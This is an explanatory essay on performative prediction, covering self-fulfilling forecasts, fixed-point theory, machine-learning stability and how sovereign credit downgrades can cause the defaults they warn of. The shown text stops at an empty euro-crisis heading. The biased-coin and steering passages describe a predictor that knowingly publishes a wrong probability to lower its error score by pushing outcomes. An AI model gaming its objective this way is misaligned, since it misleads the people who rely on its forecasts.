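# Credit ratings, central bank forecasts and the oversight of influential AI forecasters

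## When does a published forecast change what it forecasts?

A credit rating agency grades how likely a company or a government is to repay its debts. A central bank publishes the path it expects for inflation, output and sometimes its own interest rate. Lenders, employers and governments act on these forecasts, and their response can move the outcome towards the forecast or away from it. Researchers in machine learning call a forecast a performative prediction if it causally influences the outcome it predicts. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can have the same effect when many people follow their forecasts or advice.

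A bank run is the standard case of a forecast that fulfils itself. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Robert Merton (1948) tells a parable of a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, and so many depositors believe it and withdraw their money that the bank fails, when it would otherwise have survived for years. A forecast can also defeat itself. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a service that predicts light traffic on a route. Drivers who believe the prediction switch to that route, and the added traffic makes the prediction wrong.

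### From Morgenstern to the fixed point

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem made economic forecasting impossible. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he argued in his 1928 thesis that any forecast published with authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome being forecast, and that better statistics could not prevent this. Forecasts of natural events don't have this effect. Halley's comet, in Merton's example, keeps to its orbit whatever astronomers publish.

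Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy narrowly, as a forecast that starts out false and provokes behaviour that makes it true. He thought the damage came afterwards, when the prophet could cite events as proof of having been right all along, and he called the result a "reign of error". In a footnote, he named the forecast that defeats itself the "suicidal prophecy". Performative prediction is a wider idea that also covers forecasts that were already partly true and became more so once published. It suits credit ratings better, because a downgraded government usually has real budget trouble, and the hard part is to work out how much the downgrade added.

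*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, a philosophical analysis, argues that a published forecast changes the outcome only if somebody treats it as credible, somebody then acts on it, and the outcome responds to that action. Even without evidence, a forecast may be credible because of the forecaster's reputation, because others rely on it, or because a procedure prescribes its use. The paper's main example is the Oak School experiment, which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described in 1968. They told teachers that certain pupils, about a fifth of the school, had test scores indicating that they would make remarkable intellectual gains, but they had actually picked the pupils at random. Eight months later those pupils had gained significantly more IQ points than the rest. Psychologists still dispute the size of the effect, but the design is instructive because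 random selection meant that the named pupils differed from the others only in what their teachers had heard. Researchers cannot isolate the effect of a sovereign downgrade in the same way, because they cannot assign downgrades at random.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, gave the classic reply to Morgenstern. They separated private predictions, which the forecaster does not publish, from public ones, and asked whether a public prediction could allow for its own effect. A published forecast F comes true if F = R(F), where R(F) is the outcome after people have reacted to the forecast. Such a forecast is self-consistent, and mathematicians call its value a fixed point.

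At least one forecast equals the outcome it produces whenever the outcome is bounded and R is continuous, that is, has no jumps. If forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, a forecast of 0 produces an outcome of 0 or more, and a forecast of 1 produces an outcome of 1 or less. Plotted against the forecast, the outcome therefore starts on or above the diagonal line where the two are equal and ends on or below it. Because the curve is unbroken, it must meet the line at some point. Herbert Simon reached the same result in the same year for election forecasts, which may draw voters to the predicted winner or to the underdog.

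This refutes Morgenstern's claim of impossibility, but it gives a working forecaster little help. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to find the right number the forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. The response can also be discontinuous. Suppose a crisis will occur unless an authority prevents it, and the authority acts only when the published risk exceeds 50 per cent. No published number is then correct, because the crisis never happens if the number is above 50 per cent and always happens if it isn't. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that, even where the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class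 of data.

### A worked example

Suppose that next year's inflation, in per cent, equals 2 + 0.5 × forecast, because firms set their prices partly by the published figure. A forecaster who overlooks this reaction publishes 2, and inflation comes out at 3. The forecaster corrects the figure to 3 and gets 3.5, then publishes 3.5 and gets 3.75. Each round halves the distance to 4, the only self-consistent forecast, since 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. If only half as many firms used the figure, the slope would fall to 0.25 and the self-consistent forecast to about 2.7, which illustrates Palacio-Vera's point that the correct forecast depends on how much people believe it.

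The slope decides whether correction by trial and error works. All four rules in the table have 4 as their self-consistent forecast.

| Outcome rule | Successive forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 0.5 × forecast | 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 | towards 4 |
| 6 − 0.5 × forecast | 2, 5, 3.5, 4.25 | towards 4, overshooting each time |
| −2 + 1.5 × forecast | 5, 5.5, 6.25, 7.38 | away from 4 |
| 10 − 1.5 × forecast | 5, 2.5, 6.25, 0.63 | ever wider swings around 4 |

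With a slope of 1.5, a forecast of exactly 4 would still come true. But a forecast of 4.1 produces an outcome of 4.15, and correcting the forecast to 4.15 produces 4.225, because the outcome moves by 1.5 times any change in the forecast. Each honest correction therefore moves the forecast further from 4. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that a continuous response always has a fixed point, a forecast that comes true, and has only one if a change in the forecast always moves the outcome by less than the change itself, with some margin.

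Whether the slope is positive or negative depends on how people respond to what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera calls those who do the same "trackers" and those who do the opposite "hermits". Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers choosing a road are hermits. Lenders to a government can resemble depositors, since each has more reason to pull out if the others are pulling out.

A probability cannot go below 0 or above 100 per cent, so a straight line with a slope above one cannot continue for ever. An S-shaped curve is more realistic. It is flat at the bottom, where a small risk alarms nobody, steep in the middle, and flat again at the top, where everybody who could leave has left. Suppose a borrower's chance of default is 10 per cent when the published forecast is below 20 per cent and 90 per cent when it is above 60. Between those points, the chance of default rises by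 two points for every point of forecast. Forecasts of 10, 30 and 90 per cent are then all correct once published, but 30 is a tipping point. A forecaster who starts at 29 and keeps revising the forecast to match the resulting risk moves to 28, 26, 22, 14 and 10, while one who starts at 31 moves to 32, 34, 38, 46, 62 and 90, and both final forecasts are accurate.

Economists speak of multiple equilibria when several different outcomes would each confirm the expectations that produce them. A forecast of any of these outcomes would prove accurate, so accuracy gives a forecaster no reason to choose one over another. Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, modelled a group whose members each decide whether to contribute towards averting a shared disaster, which they avert only if enough of them contribute. The forecasts "just enough will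 contribute" and "nobody will contribute" are both self-fulfilling. The researchers then had a predictor repeatedly copy the latest behaviour into its next forecast, the natural way to pursue accuracy, and proved that in a fully connected group this leads with high probability to the outcome where too few contribute. Their proof assumes that everyone trusts the predictor completely, which is more trust than any real forecaster has, but it shows that pursuing accuracy can lead to the worse equilibrium even when nobody makes an error or has a bad motive.

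### Stability and optimality in machine learning

Machine-learning theory long assumed that a model's predictions do not affect the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption. Its running example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the applicant a higher interest rate, and thereby raises the risk. In the paper's framework, each model produces its own distribution of data once it is in use, so a model can meet one of two standards of success without meeting the other. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model has produced, so that retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the smallest error when each model is judged on the data it would produce after people reacted to it.

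A biased coin from their paper illustrates the difference, with numbers chosen here for illustration. One side comes up with probability 70 per cent, plus a fifth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50 per cent. A forecast of 75 per cent is stable because the excess is 25 points, a fifth of that is 5, and the coin comes up 75 per cent of the time. The usual penalty for forecasters is squared error, the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 or 0). The stable forecast has an average squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of about 83 per cent does better, at 0.1833, although the coin then comes up only about 77 per cent of the time. Overstating the probability reduces the error because it makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. A forecaster aiming only for a low error score would therefore knowingly publish the wrong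 probability.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a predictor can lower its error: learning, which means fitting the world as it stands, and steering, which means pushing the world into a state that is easier to fit. At a stable point, nothing observed contradicts the model, so the data give little indication of what it is missing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers.

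Repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, a condition that corresponds to the slope being below one. Perdomo and colleagues write ε for how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, γ for how sharply the error curves around its minimum, and β for how strongly a change in the data alters the direction of the best correction. Retraining converges if ε is smaller than γ/β and can fail to converge beyond that threshold. They tried this on a credit-scoring simulator in which loan applicants adjusted their records to improve their scores. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the applicants responded weakly, and diverged when they responded strongly. The credit records were real, but the researchers specified the applicants' response themselves, so the simulation illustrates the theorem and does not measure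 how strongly actual borrowers react.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returned to the problem of 1954 and removed two of its limits. He proved that a forecaster who may randomise can efficiently find calibrated public forecasts from observed data, even where the response to forecasts jumps. Calibration means that events given a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time. He also proved that such forecasts can be useless. Suppose that announcing 0 or 100 per cent guarantees that the forecast comes true, while announcing 50 per cent gives the event an even chance. A forecaster who always announces 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but explains none of the variation in outcomes and has a higher squared error than one who always announces 0 or always announces 100.

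### Performative power

A forecaster whom nobody heeds can ignore all this. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a firm is from that position. Let U be a population, z(u) the present data on person u (hours of video watched, say), and z_f(u) the data on the same person if the firm were to deploy predictor f. Choose a distance between the two. Performative power is then

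P = sup over f of (1/|U|) Σ_u E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

In words, P is the largest average change in people's behaviour that the firm could cause by switching to any predictor open to it ("sup" denotes the upper limit, E the expected value). In the inflation example, a forecaster who could credibly move the published figure by at most two points would have a power of one point. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing what the firm wants or where its market begins and ends. The definition is also useful for studying ratings because P is an upper limit over all possible actions, so the measured effect of any one action, such as a downgrade, gives a lower bound on P.

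Hardt and colleagues then studied what raises or lowers a firm's power in a model where people change their own features to win a favourable decision. A monopolist's power cannot exceed a multiple of the surplus its service offers over the best outside option, so it is zero if people can do as well elsewhere. Tailoring decisions to each individual raises a firm's power to the maximum. When two firms offer perfect substitutes and people go to the better offer, each firm's power is zero in equilibrium. In a related model, firms that collude have as much power as a monopolist.

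These results depend on people being free to leave a forecaster. Two rival forecasters do not check each other if a law or a contract obliges investors to heed both, and a borrower cannot escape the effects of a bad public forecast by not reading it.

### Ratings and central bank projections

A sovereign rating is an agency's graded opinion on whether a government will repay its debt. S&P and Fitch use letters that run from AAA through AA, A and BBB down to D for default, with plus and minus signs for finer grades. Moody's has an equivalent scale that starts at Aaa. One step on the scale is a notch, so a move from AA− to A+ is a one-notch downgrade. Ratings of BBB− and above (Baa3 at Moody's) count as investment grade, and many funds are not allowed to hold debt rated below that. Agencies also attach a positive, stable or negative outlook, which indicates how the rating may move next. Ratings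 rank risk without stating a probability of default, so the way to check their accuracy is to see whether lower-rated governments default more often.

Investors express their own opinion of a borrower's risk in the spread, the extra yield that the borrower pays over a safer one. Suppose France borrows for ten years at 3.4 per cent and Germany at 2.7. The French spread is then 0.7 percentage points, or 70 basis points. A rating can affect the borrower by changing the spread, since more expensive borrowing makes debt harder to repay.

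A central bank's main instrument is its policy rate, the short-term interest rate that it sets and that other borrowing costs tend to follow. It also publishes projections of inflation, growth and unemployment over the next few years, and some central banks include a path for the policy rate. Most of these projections are conditional forecasts, which describe what will happen if a stated assumption holds, often one about interest rates. The bank can use its policy rate to change the outcomes it forecasts. If it projects inflation above its target, it will normally raise the rate until the projection no longer holds. Its public statements about future rates, known as forward guidance, can start to have an effect before it changes the rate.

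### Accuracy, influence and the quality of the outcome

Judging forecasters of this kind means asking separately whether the forecast is accurate, whether it is influential, and whether the outcome it helps to select is good. Any combination of answers is possible. The comet forecast is accurate but has no influence. The rumour about Merton's bank became accurate through its influence, and it ruined the bank. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that in medicine, a doctor may predict an illness in order to prevent it, so the forecast succeeds if the illness doesn't occur. Such a success can make the forecaster look incompetent. Góis and colleagues cite the worry that when people heeded pandemic forecasts and averted the predicted outcomes, later forecasts may have lost credibility.

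Each question needs different evidence. A record of forecasts and results can show only whether a forecaster was accurate, because in the S-shaped example the forecaster at 10 per cent and the forecaster at 90 per cent have equally good records. Measuring influence means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the forecaster had published a different forecast or none, and nobody observes that alternative for a government's credit or a country's inflation. Whether the outcome is good depends on whose losses count, and a creditor and a taxpayer may reasonably disagree about that.

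## How can a downgrade cause the default it warns of?

Most governments repay maturing bonds with money from new ones, which is called rolling over the debt, so their ability to repay depends partly on whether lenders keep lending and at what interest rate. A downgrade can make lenders less willing to lend or lead them to charge more. Some lenders treat the downgrade as new information about the government, while others have to act on it regardless of their own view because a law, a fund's own rules or a loan contract refers to the rating.

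### The channels

When an agency knows something that lenders don't, its rating can change their view of the borrower. But lenders can also have reason to react to a rating that adds nothing to what they know. Carlson and Hale (2005), in *Courage to Capital?*, attribute this to ratings being public. After a downgrade, each lender knows that all the others have seen it, and may pull out for fear that the others will. Some evidence from firms suggests that ratings move prices by themselves. In April 1982 Moody's began to divide its grades more finely, so that a firm rated A became A1, A2 or A3. Kliger and Sarig, cited by Manso (2011) in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*, found that bond yields moved in the direction that the new labels implied.

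Limits on what funds may hold work differently, because fund managers may have to sell even if they think the agency is wrong. *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms* (Boot and Milbourn, 2002) traces such limits in the United States to 1936, when regulations began to bar various financial institutions from holding bonds rated below investment grade. A 1989 law extended the ban to savings and loan associations, and a later rule made money market funds limit their holdings of bonds rated below A+. Pension funds often write similar limits into their own guidelines. Where a downgrade falls on the scale can therefore matter more than its size. A one-notch downgrade from BBB− to BB+ takes a bond below investment grade and can force many holders to sell at once.

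Loan contracts often contain rating triggers, clauses that raise the interest rate or demand early repayment if the borrower's rating falls below a stated grade. In a 2002 Moody's survey cited by Manso, 87.5 per cent of firms reported such triggers. Some partnerships of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in December 2001, had to repay debt early if Enron's share price fell sharply and it also lost its investment-grade rating. A trigger takes cash from a borrower when it has least to spare. It also puts the rating agency in an awkward position, because the possibility of a downgrade becomes a reason to downgrade. Days after Enron's collapse, S&P published a report explaining that it usually ignored triggers for this reason: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense." Manso objects that ignoring triggers makes ratings inaccurate, because a firm with triggers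 will default sooner than an otherwise identical firm without them. S&P republished the report in October 2004 with a correction accepting that ratings could reflect the risk from triggers.

Banks hold large amounts of government debt, and ratings help to determine how much capital they need against it. *Do credit rating agencies provide valuable information* (Binici and Hutchison, 2018) mentions the frequent use of ratings to calculate capital requirements under Basel II, an international standard for bank regulation. Suppose a bank must have capital equal to 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, and a downgrade raises the weight on a government's bonds from 20 to 50 per cent. A holding of €100 million then requires €4 million of capital instead of €1.6 million, and the bank must find the difference or sell bonds. Central banks also lend to banks against collateral, and *Endogenous Credit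 Ratings* (Jorge, 2012) lists their rules on eligible collateral among those that rely on ratings. If a downgrade makes a bond ineligible, banks can no longer borrow against it from the central bank and have less reason to own it. This use of ratings in laws, capital rules and collateral rules, known as regulatory reliance, gives a downgrade automatic effects whether or not anyone believes the agency.

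A sovereign downgrade also affects the country's banks and firms. Agencies seldom rate them far above their government, because a government in trouble may tax them more heavily or restrict their payments abroad, and because banks lose money if it defaults on its bonds. A company can therefore be downgraded even though nothing in its own accounts has changed. If it then pays more to borrow and invests less, tax revenue falls. If the banks weaken so much that the state has to rescue them, the government bears that cost as well.

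Finally, a downgrade can raise the government's interest bill. Reinhart (2002) writes in *Default, currency crises, and sovereign credit ratings* that sovereign ratings play an important part in determining whether a country can borrow abroad and on what terms. Suppose a government's debt equals its annual national income, a fifth of the debt matures each year, and a downgrade raises the interest rate on new borrowing by one percentage point. The extra annual interest is 0.2 per cent of national income after one year's refinancing and reaches 1 per cent only after five years. This gradual rise may give the government time to adjust its budget, but it has far less time if lenders refuse to refinance the debt at all.

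### A state that must roll over its debt

Suppose a state could pay off 40 per cent of its creditors if they asked for their money today. After a good rating, 30 per cent ask, and the state repays everyone. After a bad rating, 50 per cent ask, the money runs out and the state defaults. Either rating would prove correct once the agency issued it, so both are self-consistent forecasts.

The rating decides the outcome only for states whose resources fall in the middle range.

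| Share of creditors the state can pay off | After a good rating (30% leave) | After a bad rating (50% leave) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | default | default |
| 40% | repayment | default |
| 60% | repayment | repayment |

The example simplifies a model from *Equilibrium Rating and Debt Crises* (Holden, Natvik and Vigier, 2016), later published as *Credit Rating and Debt Crises* (2018). In the model, each creditor can leave and receive 1 now, or stay and receive a larger sum V later if the state survives and nothing if it defaults. A state that can pay off every creditor survives any run, and one whose resources fall below zero defaults even if everyone stays. Between those limits, all creditors gain if they all stay, but no creditor gains by staying alone.

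In this example, an outside credit line that raised the state's resources from 40 to 55 per cent would let it survive either rating. Jorge, who studies a similar model, finds that even a small amount of official money can prevent a borrower that is solvent but short of cash from defaulting, because creditors have less reason to leave when they expect it to survive. He also identifies "crisis zones", in which the borrower's finances are close to the point of default. Creditors in these zones are unsure what the others will do, so they give extra weight to public signals such as ratings and market prices, and slightly worse news can make many of them leave.

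### How a rating can create a second equilibrium

Carlson and Hale asked what happens when an agency starts rating a previously unrated country. If all creditors knew exactly how much the state could repay, there would be two symmetric equilibria, one in which they all stay and one in which they all leave.

Creditors have different private estimates, and this can remove one of the equilibria. Creditors with very pessimistic estimates leave whatever the others do. Those with slightly better estimates can work out that some will leave, so they leave too, and the same reasoning then applies to creditors with more hopeful estimates. Similar reasoning starts with the most confident creditors, who stay whatever happens, and extends to those who are less confident. If private information is precise enough, the two chains of reasoning meet at a single cut-off, and the state defaults if its resources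 are below it.

A rating weakens this effect because it gives all creditors the same information. Let β be the precision (one divided by the variance) of each creditor's private estimate, γ the precision of what everyone already knows, and α the precision of the agency's information. Without an agency, there is a single equilibrium if β is at least γ²/2π. With an agency, β must be at least (γ + α)²/2π. If the agency's information is as precise as the existing public information, the required private precision quadruples.

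To see which case was more realistic, Carlson and Hale used 600 annual S&P ratings of developing countries between 1983 and 2003. About 2 per cent were in default and half were speculative grade. They estimated that, without an agency, there is a single equilibrium if private information is at least about two-thirds as precise as the existing public information. With an agency whose rating is as precise as that public information, private information must be almost three times as precise as the existing public information. They meant the calculation as a rough guide, but it suggests that ratings could easily turn one equilibrium into several.

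A newly rated country can then move to a better or worse equilibrium than before, and later rating changes may make it jump between them. Even where only one equilibrium remains, a rating agency makes lending respond more strongly to changes in the country's finances, because more creditors change their minds at the same time. The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out an important benefit. Research is expensive, and ratings may bring in lenders who could not otherwise judge the country. The result therefore shows a risk of being rated but doesn't settle whether a country would be better off without a rating.

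### An agency that only wants to be right

On 6 May 2010 Angela Merkel and Nicolas Sarkozy complained in a joint letter that an agency had downgraded Greece before the size of the country's rescue package was known. They wrote that this "must make us ponder the rating agencies' role in propagating crises". Holden and colleagues quote the letter and remark that politicians have an interest in blaming someone else, but they take the complaint seriously and ask whether even an unbiased agency could make a crisis worse.

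In their model, the agency receives an imperfect estimate of the state's resources and gives a good or a bad rating. It scores a point if a good rating precedes repayment or a bad rating precedes default. Each creditor sees the rating and also has a private estimate. Creditors stay only if they think the chance of repayment is at least λ = 1/(δV), where δ is the value they place on later money relative to money now, and V is the repayment to a creditor who stays, as a multiple of what one who leaves gets. If V is 1.5 and creditors value later money at 90 per cent of money now, they require a repayment chance of about 74 per cent. If a cash shortage lowers δ to 80 per cent, they require about 83 per cent. Liquidity is tight when λ is high and easy when it is low. Without an agency, the state defaults if it can pay off less than a share λ of its creditors.

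The agency doesn't need cash, so it doesn't share the creditors' caution. When liquidity is tight, a creditor who is undecided about staying already has fairly favorable private information, since those with less favorable information have left. A good rating agrees with what this creditor believes and changes little. A bad rating has more effect because it contradicts that belief and can make the creditor leave. When liquidity is plentiful, the undecided creditor has unfavorable private information, so a good rating is the one that contradicts it.

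The agency anticipates all this, which adds to the effect. Suppose, for illustration, that states without a rating default if they can pay off less than 80 per cent of their creditors, and that a good rating leaves this threshold at 80 but a bad rating raises it to 90. If the agency estimates a state's resources at 82 per cent, a neutral observer with the same information would predict repayment. But an agency that aims only to be accurate does better by giving a bad rating, because a bad rating comes true if actual resources are anywhere below 90, which leaves 8 points for error, while a good rating comes true only if they are above 80, which leaves 2. Its best cut-off is 85, where both ratings are equally likely to come true. States between 80 and 90 now default if they receive a bad rating, and on average about half of them receive one. Default becomes as common as if every state needed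 85 per cent, so the agency has made default more likely when it was already likely.

By the same reasoning, ratings make default rarer in easy markets. If states would default below 20 per cent without a rating, and a good rating lowers that threshold to 10 per cent, the agency sets its cut-off at 15 per cent. Holden and colleagues therefore call the effect of ratings procyclical, meaning it strengthens whatever the market is already doing. They add that forcing agencies to give better ratings in a crisis would probably fail, because creditors would know about the policy and trust good ratings less.

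The finding that ratings can increase default is easier to apply to government bonds than the finding that they can reduce it. In the model, ratings reduce default only if λ is below one half, which requires creditors who stay to be promised more than twice what those who leave receive. That could happen in a market where sellers take very heavy losses, but Carlson and Hale treat returns of that size as extreme. Holden and colleagues also find a middle range of λ in which ratings have no effect. This finding depends on a simplifying assumption that creditors ignore a rating fully consistent with their own estimate. If creditors instead followed the ordinary rules of probability, a rating would usually have some influence on them, though Holden and colleagues expect the procyclical pattern to remain.

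### Manso's loop between rating and interest

In the model that Gustavo Manso published in 2013, a contract ties the borrower's interest payment, or coupon, to its rating. The coupon affects the borrower's decision to default, which in turn affects the rating. Creditors don't interpret the rating. The borrower is a firm whose cash flow varies randomly. Its owners keep paying its debts while the firm is worth keeping, and default when cash flow falls to a certain level. The agency chooses the levels of cash flow at which the rating changes, and wants each grade to correspond to a stated range of default probabilities.

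If the agency becomes stricter, the firm gets a lower rating at the same cash flow and pays a higher coupon. The owners then default sooner, at a higher level of cash flow, which makes the stricter ratings accurate. Lenient ratings become accurate in the same way, because they lower the coupon and delay default. Manso proves that there is always a most lenient and a harshest equilibrium, though they may coincide. To find the most lenient one, he starts with the owners' best response to the most generous possible ratings, lets the agency correct its ratings, lets the owners respond again, and repeats until nothing changes. Starting from the strictest ratings leads to the harshest one. If the coupon is fixed, ratings don't affect when the firm defaults, so there is only one equilibrium.

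Ratings are equally accurate in every equilibrium, but the losses differ greatly. In Manso's base case, bankruptcy destroys 20 per cent of the firm's asset value. The present value of expected bankruptcy losses is about 10 per cent of asset value in the harsh equilibrium and almost nothing in the lenient one. This case assumes that cash flow tends to return to a long-run average. If shocks to cash flow are permanent, as in the standard random walk with a trend, he finds only one equilibrium. The 10 per cent figure therefore shows how large the effect can be for a particular kind of firm, though he did not estimate it from actual defaults.

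Where there are several equilibria, a small shock can have a large effect. For example, a slight rise in interest rates may remove the lenient equilibrium. The rating then falls by several notches, or the firm defaults at once, although its business has hardly changed. Analysts call this a credit cliff. In Manso's model it can happen while every rating is accurate, even though from outside it may look as if the agency missed the problem and then overreacted.

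Downgrading firms that fail a stress test seems prudent, but it can lead to the harsh equilibrium. After Enron, Moody's announced that it would run stress tests to check whether a firm could survive if all its rating triggers went off. A firm whose harsh equilibrium involves immediate default will fail such a test. If Moody's downgrades it for failing, the triggers do go off and the firm defaults, although a lenient rating would have been just as accurate. Manso concludes that failing the test is not in itself a reason for a downgrade.

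Competition can have the same result. Suppose two agencies rate a firm, each wants to be the more accurate, and the firm's coupon depends on the lower of the two ratings. If both are lenient, either one can switch to the harsh ratings. The coupon then rises and default comes sooner, which makes the switching agency's ratings accurate and its rival's inaccurate. Only the harsh equilibrium remains. The reverse happens if the coupon depends on the higher rating. Both kinds of contract are common. Manso cites a check of 50 loan contracts from 1993 to 2008, in which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average.

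The model does not fit governments exactly. A state has no shareholders who let it default when their shares become worthless, and most government bonds pay a fixed coupon. But a state that refinances short-term debt also pays more interest after a downgrade, and its ministers may compare the cost of continuing to pay with the cost of default. Manso also assumes that nobody can change the firm's cash flow. If owners could choose riskier or safer investments, he says, a harsh agency might sometimes do more good than a lenient one.

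### When a rating prevents the bad outcome

Boot and Milbourn study a firm that can choose between a safe project and a risky one. Suppose it borrows 100. The safe project pays 170 for certain. The risky one pays 200 with a probability of 60 per cent and otherwise nothing. If we ignore ordinary interest, lenders who expect the firm to choose the safe project ask for 100 back. Those who expect the risky one ask for about 167, since 60 per cent of 167 is about 100.

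If the firm owes 100, it keeps 70 from the safe project and can expect only 60 from the risky one, so it chooses the safe project. If it owes 167, it keeps about 3 from the safe project and can expect 20 from the risky one, so it chooses the risky one. Either way, the lenders' expectation proves correct. Suppose some lenders follow a good rating and ask for 100, while the others still expect the risky project and ask for 167. With these numbers, the firm chooses the safe project if more than five-eighths of the money comes from lenders who follow the rating. The other lenders can work this out, so they lower their price.

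*Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms* (Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits, 2006) calls the rating a "focal point" and gives an important role to credit watch, the procedure by which an agency warns that it may change a rating. While on watch, the firm can promise specific steps to protect its credit, and the agency can leave the rating alone if the firm takes them. The threat of a downgrade is credible because enough investors must follow the rating. Rules on what funds may hold therefore force sales after a downgrade, but they can also give a borrower a strong reason to avoid one. This only works if the borrower can still change course, and a government that has to refinance its debt within days may not be able to.

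### Should the borrower pay the agency?

Under the issuer-pays model, borrowers pay for their own ratings, and critics say this encourages agencies to rate them too favourably. Manso argues that a small fee could be useful if the borrower pays it continuously for as long as it avoids default. If the fee is tiny compared with the value of the agency's reputation, the agency still puts accuracy first. But when several sets of ratings would be equally accurate, it prefers the one under which the borrower survives longest, which is the lenient equilibrium. He thinks the industry is close to this arrangement, because no single client is worth as much to an agency as its reputation. Larger fees can bias ratings instead of only deciding between equally accurate ones. He cites evidence from mortgage-backed securities, where a few large issuers provided much of the business and received unduly favourable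 ratings.

*An Equilibrium Theory of Credit Rating* (Holden, Natvik and Vigier, 2014), an earlier version of their paper, reached the opposite conclusion. In its model, the agency gains more from a correct good rating than from a correct bad one, and creditors know this. They therefore give little weight to good ratings, which may reflect only the bias. A bad rating alarms them more than it would from an unbiased agency, because the agency must have had very unfavourable information to overcome its preference. On average, this bias makes default more common, and by the same reasoning a bias towards bad ratings makes it rarer.

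The two results differ partly because of what responds to the rating. In Manso's model a contract sets the coupon, so the coupon follows the rating even when the signatories no longer trust it. In the model by Holden and colleagues, creditors consider the agency's motives when they respond to a rating. A small fee is therefore easier to defend for borrowers whose main danger comes from rating triggers or fixed rules than for those who depend on lenders' confidence.

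The quality of the agency's information also matters. Holden and colleagues obtained their result for an agency whose estimate is less precise than an individual creditor's. They then describe an agency that knows the state's resources exactly. It can give any state in the middle range either rating and be certain that the rating will come true. A slight preference for good ratings would lead it to choose the good one, and creditors would have no reason to discount its good ratings, since they would all still prove correct. The fee could therefore work as Manso intended even with sceptical creditors, but only if the agency knows a great deal.

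*Credit Ratings and Investments* reports a laboratory study of how people respond to ratings. Participants played investment games in which success depended on what others did, in markets with and without an agency whose ratings might be inflated. The ratings had both good and bad effects on real outcomes, but the overall effect was positive and came mainly through investors' beliefs. Participants evidently did not discount the ratings enough to remove the benefit. This gives Manso's side some support, although a laboratory game has none of the forced sales or contract clauses of a real market. Agencies typically rate governments without being asked, as Holden and colleagues point out, so the fee may not be available for governments anyway.

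## How strong is the evidence that sovereign downgrades deepen crises?

Studies that separate a rating's effect from that of the news behind it show that ratings affect what firms pay to borrow and how much they invest. The evidence that a downgrade has pushed a government closer to default is weaker, because most of it comes from crises in which rating agencies and lenders were reacting to the same events.

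### Separating the rating from the news

Suppose a government admits that its deficit is twice what it had reported. Lenders raise the yield they demand by 0.8 percentage points, an agency downgrades the country a week later, and the yield rises by another 0.2 points. A researcher who compares yields at the start and end of the month finds a one-point rise, although the downgrade caused at most 0.2 points of it. Economists call this an identification problem, because seeing a rating and a yield move together doesn't show which moved the other, or whether something else moved both.

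Causation can also run from yields to ratings, because higher interest payments widen a government's deficit, which agencies take into account. Comparing only the days around an announcement removes much of the other news, but it can understate the effect of a downgrade. Lenders who expect one sell in advance, so prices may barely move when it comes. *Credit ratings and the pricing of sovereign debt during the euro crisis* (Aizenman, Binici and Hutchison, 2013) cites a 2010 finding by Ismailescu and Kazemi that markets in emerging countries' debt anticipated bad rating news in this way.

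Events after a downgrade are no easier to interpret, because a firm that gets worse may be continuing a decline that began earlier. *Is There a Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Credit Rating Announcements?* (Carvalho, Laux and Pereira, 2014) cites figures for firms between 1970 and 1997. After a first downgrade, further downgrades outnumbered upgrades by 15 to 1, and almost a quarter of the firms were downgraded again within a year.

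Carvalho and his co-authors tried to allow for this with ratings of firms from 1990 to 2011. They matched downgraded firms with similar firms that had not been downgraded, and separately applied a statistical correction for how agencies choose which firms to downgrade. A fall from investment grade to speculative grade raised the probability of default within a year by at least 3 per cent, and a fall from speculative to highly speculative grade by at least 12 per cent. But agencies see confidential company information that the researchers could not match on. If that information was bad, the downgraded firms were already more likely to default than the firms matched with them. Moody's has acknowledged "that its ratings can potentially become self-fulfilling forecasts", but this concedes only that the effect is possible and does not indicate its size.

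### East Asia, 1997–98

Thailand gave up defending its currency in July 1997, and foreign lenders pulled out of one East Asian country after another. The rating agencies had given several of these countries good ratings and then downgraded them quickly. South Korea's rating fell from well inside investment grade to below it within weeks.

In *The Procyclical Role of Rating Agencies*, Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz (1999) argued that the agencies had failed to foresee the crisis and then overreacted to protect their reputations. They compared actual ratings with ratings predicted from each country's economic figures, and concluded that the agencies had downgraded by more than the figures justified, making foreign loans more expensive and harder to get. In *Sovereign credit ratings*, Mora (2006) made a similar comparison but found that ratings had been higher than predicted before the crisis and had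 mostly matched the predictions during it. On her reading, the agencies were slow to act, and the downgrades corrected ratings that had been too high.

This dispute is about whether the downgrades were excessive, not whether they did damage. Even a fully justified downgrade can force funds to sell. The comparison is also biased in the agencies' favour. If a downgrade drives lenders away and the economy shrinks as a result, the economic figures get worse, and a prediction based on those figures will make the downgrade look justified. This is the same error that Merton's prophet makes when he cites the course of events as proof that he was right.

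### The euro crisis

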